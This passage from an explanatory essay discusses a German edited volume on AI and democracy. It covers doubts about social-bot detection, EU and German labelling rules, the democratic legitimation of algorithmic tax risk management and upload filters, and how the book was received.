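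He traces the high figures in earlier studies to faulty detection. Many researchers counted every account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot, although the member of parliament Johannes Kahrs and the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann regularly exceeded that number. Others took eight digits at the end of a username as a sign of automation, although Twitter was adding such digits to most new names. More recent studies relied on Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated. It classified members of the US Congress and Nobel laureates as bots but missed an account that had automatically tweeted the chimes of Big Ben for ten years.

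Gallwitz and Kreil also tried to reproduce a study of the Twitter followers of German parties. Botometer classified 270,000 of 520,000 accounts as bots. A manual check of a representative sample of 109 of these supposed bots found none that looked even remotely automated.

This is strong evidence against the figure of 270,000, but it does not prove that there were no bots. With no bots found among 109 accounts, the true share could still be as high as about 2.7 per cent, or some 7,000 of the 270,000. The sample also excluded accounts that Botometer had classed as human, and the Big Ben case suggests that some of those were bots. A manual check would also miss a bot that writes like a person. Gallwitz replied that no such program existed, since even the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku, with 350,000 lines of code, could usually be recognised as a program at the first probing question. He was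 probably right about 2020, but language models have since made such bots possible.

His definition also leaves out some of the deception that worries lawyers. He mentions about 70 fake Twitter accounts that praised homeopathy in identical phrases and were probably run by one person, perhaps with some automation. He does not count them as social bots because they apparently did not interact automatically with real users. Yet they made one person's approval look like that of 70, and this kind of deception is what makes bots objectionable.

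Later legal scholars have taken the doubts about detection seriously. Laude (2021), in *Automatisierte Meinungsbeeinflussung*, stresses the need to validate suspected bot accounts. Dürr sees no direct influence of bots on the results of votes and acknowledges the methodological problems, but holds that the state has a duty to protect public debate despite the thin evidence. Iben, in *Staatlicher Schutz vor Meinungsrobotern* (2021), also derives a state responsibility from the communication rights. This partly answers Gallwitz, because lawmakers may act against a risk before anyone has measured the damage. But the less they know about the risk, the milder the measure should be.

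If social bots were rare, von Ungern-Sternberg's central argument would still hold. Whether the law may forbid someone to invent supporters does not depend on how many people do it, and her example of the Latin American women would hold without any automation. Her case for a ban specifically on bots would be much weaker, since such a ban would restrict speech for little benefit. A challenge to an election would almost certainly fail, because so few bots could hardly have changed the distribution of seats. Her use of the bot as a leading example of how AI changes opinion formation would be weakened most.

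Hunting for bots also harms people who are wrongly accused. During a Canadian election campaign, people accused a prolific account of being a bot, but it belonged to a retired man tweeting under his real name. Gallwitz argues that the word "bot" now serves mainly to discredit and dehumanise people with other opinions. The rarer real bots are, the larger the share of accounts flagged by a detection program that will belong to humans.

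In 2017 Kind and colleagues considered bot activity on Twitter proven, but found hardly any evidence of how it affects political opinion. An argument for forbidding fake supporters should therefore rely on fairness between speakers, as Dürr's does, rather than on a measured change in how people vote.

### Labels instead of a ban

German and European lawmakers have chosen disclosure over a general ban on bots. Three sets of rules now apply.

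| Rule | Applies since | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Media Treaty, sections 18(3) and 93(4) | November 2020 | Account users; social networks | Label automated posts from accounts that look like a person's |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers of AI systems; in some cases those who use them | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; disclose deepfakes and certain texts |
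| EU regulation on political advertising | October 2025 | Sponsors, advertising services and publishers | Label political advertisements and name the sponsor; restrict targeting |

The State Media Treaty fits the classic social bot best. Its labelling duty also covers prepared messages that a program only sends out, so even a crude script needs a label. But the duty applies to "content or messages", and it is doubtful whether an automated like counts as either. A person who copies text from a language model and posts it by hand probably falls outside the duty too, because no program controls the account.

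Enforcement is harder still. Gallwitz compares a labelling duty for bots to one for pickpockets, since anyone who sets out to deceive is unlikely to announce it. Dürr also sees enforcement problems, but thinks the duty is more than symbolic, partly because the treaty involves the platforms. He reads section 93 as requiring them to provide a labelling function and to label bots they know of, but not to monitor all accounts. That limit is sensible, since a platform that had to check every account would probably rely on automatic detection and label some human users as bots.

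Article 50 of the AI Act covers programs that converse with people, including chatbots that were never presented as human. A simple script that reposts every tweet containing a certain word is probably not an AI system under the Act, so only the German rule applies to it. The Act also requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign that reviews its AI-generated posts and takes editorial responsibility for them can therefore omit this disclosure.

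The advertising regulation comes closest to von Ungern-Sternberg's example from 2016. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and expressly agreed to this use. The regulation forbids all profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions. It also largely excludes sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. A campaign that used such sensitive data to send Latin American women posts from false profiles would probably break several of these rules, whether a person or a program ran the accounts.

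Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their services in the EU in autumn 2025. Parties that would have labelled their advertisements lost a transparent way to reach voters, while people who run false profiles do not need to buy advertisements.

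## What does the book say about algorithms in government, and how has it been received?

The rules on bots and feeds protect voters before an election. The democratic principle also governs how the winners use their power afterwards, because every official decision must be traceable to the people. German lawyers call this link democratic legitimation. In the index of Unger and von Ungern-Sternberg's volume, all the pages listed under "legitimation" are in the second part, which deals with the exercise of public authority.

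### From the ballot to the tax notice

An income tax notice shows how the link works. Voters in a German state elect its parliament, and the parliament elects the head of government. The head of government appoints a finance minister, whose administration appoints the official who handles the tax return. Lawyers call this series of appointments *personal* legitimation. The official also applies an income tax act passed by elected representatives and follows instructions for which the minister answers to parliament. This control over the content of decisions is *substantive* legitimation.

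In decisions of 1990 and 1995, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the two links must together reach a sufficient level, and that more important decisions require a higher level. A strong link can make up for a weak one. For example, no minister may instruct a judge, but statutes bind judges more strictly to compensate.

Ordinary software fits this doctrine well. The Income Tax Act contains the formula for calculating income tax, and a program that applies it carries out what parliament decided.

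A learning program is harder to fit in because no person has written its rules. Katharina Zweig, one of the computer scientists behind the study of Google's search results, explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zweig, Otte and colleagues, 2023), a magazine issue from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, that such a program extracts its rules from past data by statistical methods. Her example is a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) that predicts whether someone will buy a car.

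A tax office could build such a tree from old returns. Suppose officials have checked 10,000 returns and corrected 1,000 of them. The program tests every available question to find the one that best separates the corrected returns from the others. Asking whether the taxpayer moved house is useless, since 10 per cent of returns needed correction both among people who had moved and among those who hadn't. Asking whether the taxpayer claims a long commute works better, since 30 per cent of the returns with such a claim needed correction (600 of 2,000), compared with 5 per cent of the rest (400 of 8,000). The program puts this question at the top of the tree and repeats the search within each group.

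No official decided that long commutes are suspicious, and no statute classifies them that way. Anyone can trace a tax return through the finished decision tree and see how the tree reached its result. But the tree does not show whether commuters tend to exaggerate or the pattern is a coincidence, so the minister could tell parliament what the program did but could not justify it.

One can object that people still made the important choices. Zweig stresses that humans select the training data, the method and the standard of quality. More than 20 methods exist for building decision trees, and each can produce a different tree from the same data, so somebody is responsible for choosing the method. Ministers never chose the intuitions of experienced tax inspectors either, and a program, unlike an inspector, can be run on thousands of test cases before anyone relies on it.

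This objection is good, but it holds only if the people responsible can correct the program. A superior can ask an inspector for her reasons and forbid her to act on them. To have similar control over a learning system, officials need to know which patterns it uses, test its results and be able to switch it off. If they just buy it and accept its output, an official is still formally in charge, but the substantive link to parliament is very weak.

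Sebastian Unger's chapter, "Democratic Rule and Artificial Intelligence", deals with this problem of attribution. The index lists page 120 under learning systems, modes of organisation and the chain of attribution (*Zurechnungszusammenhang*), a term it lists for no other chapter. It lists accountability and a duty of transparency on page 124, and data protection law on the pages after that. Unger also discusses the *Untermaßverbot*, the constitutional rule that the state may not protect people too little.

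Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, writes about the legitimation of legal decisions. His topics include big data, blockchain and legal technology (software that does lawyers' work). Such software often only prepares a decision that a person then signs. This formally preserves the chain of legitimation, but a busy official may sign whatever the software produces.

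In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the credit agency Schufa that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when it grants or refuses a loan. The case concerned data protection and a private company, but the reasoning fits public authorities equally well.

Earlier that year, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on laws that allowed the police in Hesse and Hamburg to analyse combined databases automatically. It required parliament itself to set the essential limits on the data and the methods, and it allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. The court relied on the right to control one's personal data, but its ruling also strengthens democratic legitimation because elected representatives now have to decide what such a system may do.

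### Which tax returns does a human being check?

Nadja Braun Binder's chapter is about automated tax assessment, which is already in use in Germany. Since January 2017, the country's Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess tax entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. It also allows them to use a risk management system, a program that selects returns for closer review.

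The federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover taxation or social security, is stricter. It allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority no discretion. Calculating income tax meets the second condition fairly well because the amount follows from the statute. But the risk management system selects which tax returns to check, which involves discretion because any sensible selection requires weighing the likely gain against the effort.

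A nurse might declare her wages, a donation and the cost of a long commute. Her employer has already reported the wages to the tax office, and her health insurer has reported her contributions. The program compares these figures with her return and can also use data from earlier years. It then applies its risk criteria. If it finds nothing unusual, it calculates the tax and issues the notice without an official seeing the return. If it flags the commuting costs as a risk, an official examines them.

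The return can also reach a human being if the nurse writes an explanation in a special field of the form, which takes the case out of full automation. The Fiscal Code also requires that officials can select cases themselves and that the system sends enough randomly chosen returns for full examination. The authorities must check regularly whether the system is meeting its aims.

The criteria are largely secret. The Fiscal Code prohibits publishing details if this could endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax. If everyone knew, for example, that the tax office checked commuting costs only above 4,000 euros, many people would claim 3,900.

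Secrecy does little to stop the nurse from contesting the amount she owes. She can object to the notice and then go to court, where judges will examine the amount in full without needing to know why the program selected her return. But secrecy weakens control over how the program selects returns. If it kept choosing single parents or people with foreign names, each of them would see only the inquiry about their own return. People whom the system wrongly spares have no reason to complain.

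This matters constitutionally because equal taxation depends on equal enforcement. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court objected to the taxation of interest because the authorities could do so little to check what savers declared, and in 2004 it struck down a tax on gains from securities for a similar reason. A risk filter that systematically overlooked one kind of income could bring back the same inequality, and outsiders would struggle to notice it.

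Learning systems can only learn from errors that officials have found. If inspectors used to concentrate on commuters, the data will contain many errors by commuters and few by landlords. The program then sends inspectors more commuters' returns, and they find more errors there. The random checks required by the Fiscal Code are the best remedy. If officials fully examine 1,000 randomly chosen returns that the filter would have passed and find 50 wrong, they know that about 5 per cent of the returns it passes contain errors, and they can see who benefits from its mistakes.

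The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer examination. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator, although this was not needed for that purpose. Parents could not discover this from their own files.

Germany could keep the criteria from taxpayers and still show them to a parliamentary committee, the audit offices and the data protection authorities. That would preserve much of the control that legitimation requires, with little harm to tax collection. Braun Binder discusses data protection control and the Freedom of Information Act on page 170. She covers the risks of AI and machine learning from page 174, and transparency later. The Fiscal Code refers only to "automated" systems. Parliament therefore authorised fixed and learned criteria in the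 same words, although learned criteria are much harder for it to control.

Zweig argues that people can rely on a machine's decisions only where they can check the quality of those decisions. An insurer's risk classes, for example, can be checked against later claims. A tax return selected for examination is similar, since the examination shows whether the return was wrong. But a pandemic lockdown has no close precedent, and experts still disagree afterwards about whether it was right. Zweig concludes that AI cannot replace human beings in such political decisions. More capable models do not by themselves remove her objection, because it concerns whether results can be checked.

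### Private filters and armed robots

Albert Ingold's chapter on "content curation" in social networks is related to the chapters on feeds in the first part of the book, but its main examples include upload filters, programs that examine a video or picture and may block it before anyone can see it. Platforms often use them because the law makes them liable for what their users publish. A private company then enforces a public rule before any court has considered the case, which is a good reason to treat filtering as a question of public authority. The index lists three pages of Ingold's chapter under legitimation, many under the standard that a filter applies (*Filtermaßstab*), and others under fundamental rights, censorship and "cyber courts".

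The EU's copyright directive of April 2019 made the problem urgent a few months before the book appeared. It holds large platforms liable for their users' copyright infringements unless they make best efforts to keep protected works off their services. Germany's implementing act of 2021 sets part of the standard for the filters. For instance, it presumes that a user may include up to 15 seconds of someone else's film in her own video if she uses less than half of the film and combines it with other material. A platform must normally leave such a video online while it deals with a complaint.

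Here parliament wrote a rule that programmers can apply, much closer to the income tax formula than to a decision tree learned from data. This only works for things a program can measure, such as a length of fifteen seconds, and parody is much harder to detect. A similar rule is even harder to imagine for hate speech or disinformation, so the platform applies its own standards. Those standards have no democratic legitimation. A private company doesn't ordinarily need any, but the lack of it becomes a problem when the state relies on the company's standards to enforce its laws.

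Thomas Burri and Markus Christen write about a scheme for ethically assessing autonomous systems in the security sector. The chapter fits in the second part because armed force is the most drastic form of public authority. Since 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court has required the Bundestag's approval for armed missions abroad. If a weapon selected its targets by learned criteria, the Bundestag would still have to approve the mission but would have less influence on whom the weapon attacks.

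Besides international law and human rights, Burri and Christen discuss public opinion, deliberation, the right to vote and freedom of assembly, topics that connect their chapter with the first half of the book. When police use a robot at a demonstration, for example, they exercise state power over people who are trying to influence the state. Even if the robot never touches anyone, people who stay home for fear of it lose a chance to take part in democratic debate.

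### One review and a footnote

On 1 March 2018, a week after the conference that led to the book, the radio station Deutschlandfunk reported on the event. Universität Trier's *Publikationsverzeichnis Prof. Dr. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg* (2024), a list of her publications and media appearances, includes this report and a single review of the book, which Stephan Meyer published in the journal *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts* in 2020. Edited volumes usually get fewer reviews than monographs. The others on her list have at most three, while her 2008 monograph on religious freedom has twelve.

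Meyer's review is nine pages, long for a conference volume, and he knew the subject well. According to his profile at TH Wildau, a university of applied sciences near Berlin (*Prof. Dr. Stephan Meyer*), he spoke in 2018 about transparency when public authorities use AI. In 2019 he published an article on whether EU law may require national authorities to use it. He had some connection to the book, since he had contributed to a volume that von Ungern-Sternberg co-edited in 2011, and Mohr Siebeck publishes both the journal and the book. Both lists cite the review without giving its verdict.

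Von Ungern-Sternberg also posted the manuscript of her chapter separately on the research platform SSRN, where readers have downloaded it at least 963 times. This may help explain why the clearest citation in later work is to her chapter and not to the book as a whole.

That citation is in a footnote to *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation* (2021), an essay by the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski and the political scientist Thorsten Thiel for a working group of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. They write that the debate on AI and democracy has concentrated on the concerns that digital media polarise and manipulate the population and that platform companies have too much power. They say both concerns come from an older debate about digitalisation. They give three examples of work that applies these concerns directly to AI: von Ungern-Sternberg's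 chapter, a 2016 book by Yvonne Hofstetter, and a 2020 book by Paul Nemitz and Matthias Pfeffer.

The description is largely fair for her chapter. Social bots and filter bubbles were familiar topics before 2018, and she treats both as effects of AI. But the word "directly" is a little harsh, because she first identifies the features of online debate that intelligent programs cause and sets the others aside.

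The description does not fit the second part of the book. How a tax office selects returns and the use of autonomous weapons have nothing to do with polarisation or the power of platforms. Only Ingold's chapter clearly overlaps with the older debate. Rostalski and Thiel made no error, since they cite one chapter and don't claim to judge the rest. But their picture of the German debate would have looked less narrow if they had included the chapters on public authority.

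Rostalski and Thiel want to move on from analysing dangers to asking how citizens can still understand and take part in decisions. They start with the individual. Someone who lets a program handle a class of decisions gives it a general authorisation and loses the freedom to decide differently in a particular case. If she does this often enough, they argue, she may no longer see herself as the author of her own life, and will then lose interest in community affairs as well. They give no evidence for this last step. As they acknowledge, delegation also frees time for other things, and politics could be one of them.

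Still, the idea of a general authorisation describes a parliament's position fairly well. When the Bundestag allowed risk management in taxation, it made one general decision and left millions of individual decisions to a system whose details it does not see.

Rostalski and Thiel come closest to the subject of the book's second part when they discuss AI in politics. A government might use AI to calculate what the population prefers, and with AI it might even pursue long-term goals such as climate protection better than elected politicians do. They warn against treating such a calculation as the only acceptable way to decide, and suggest programs that display the alternatives to a decision. Another objection, from German legitimation doctrine, is that even a perfect calculation of people's wishes would not make the program answerable to them, because they could not vote it out of office.

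The book also has institutional links to a later conference. In March 2020 the University of Trier hosted a conference of young public lawyers on the digital state, with support from the institute that von Ungern-Sternberg directed. Greve, Gwiasda and colleagues published the papers in *Der digitalisierte Staat* (2020). Its preface describes the volume's aim in almost the same words as the preface of the 2019 book, with "digital change" in place of "technical progress". At the conference, David Hug and Eva Ricarda Lautsch, two members of Unger's editorial team in Bochum, helped to found a working group that discussed whether computers could be machines of reason.

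Two of the contributors work on the same problem, although similar wording in a preface does not show that they adopted the book's arguments. Dorothea Mund argues for a right to a human decision, which would require the administration to reserve some decisions for people or at least let a person review them. Lasse Ramson examines online voting and proposes a more flexible standard of democratic legitimation because he considers the Constitutional Court's requirements too strict.

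Burri, Ingold and von Ungern-Sternberg have continued to work together as co-editors of a series on the state and digital society. Its third volume, Lydia Wolff's *Algorithmen als Richter* (2022), examines the constitutional limits on programs that decide court cases. Wolff worked at the Trier institute while von Ungern-Sternberg directed it, so the series is better evidence of a continuing research network than of the 2019 book's influence on outsiders.

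The Austrian parliamentary study of 2025 and the HIIG paper of 2026 also deal with democracy and AI or digital knowledge, but a shared subject is even weaker evidence that the book influenced them.
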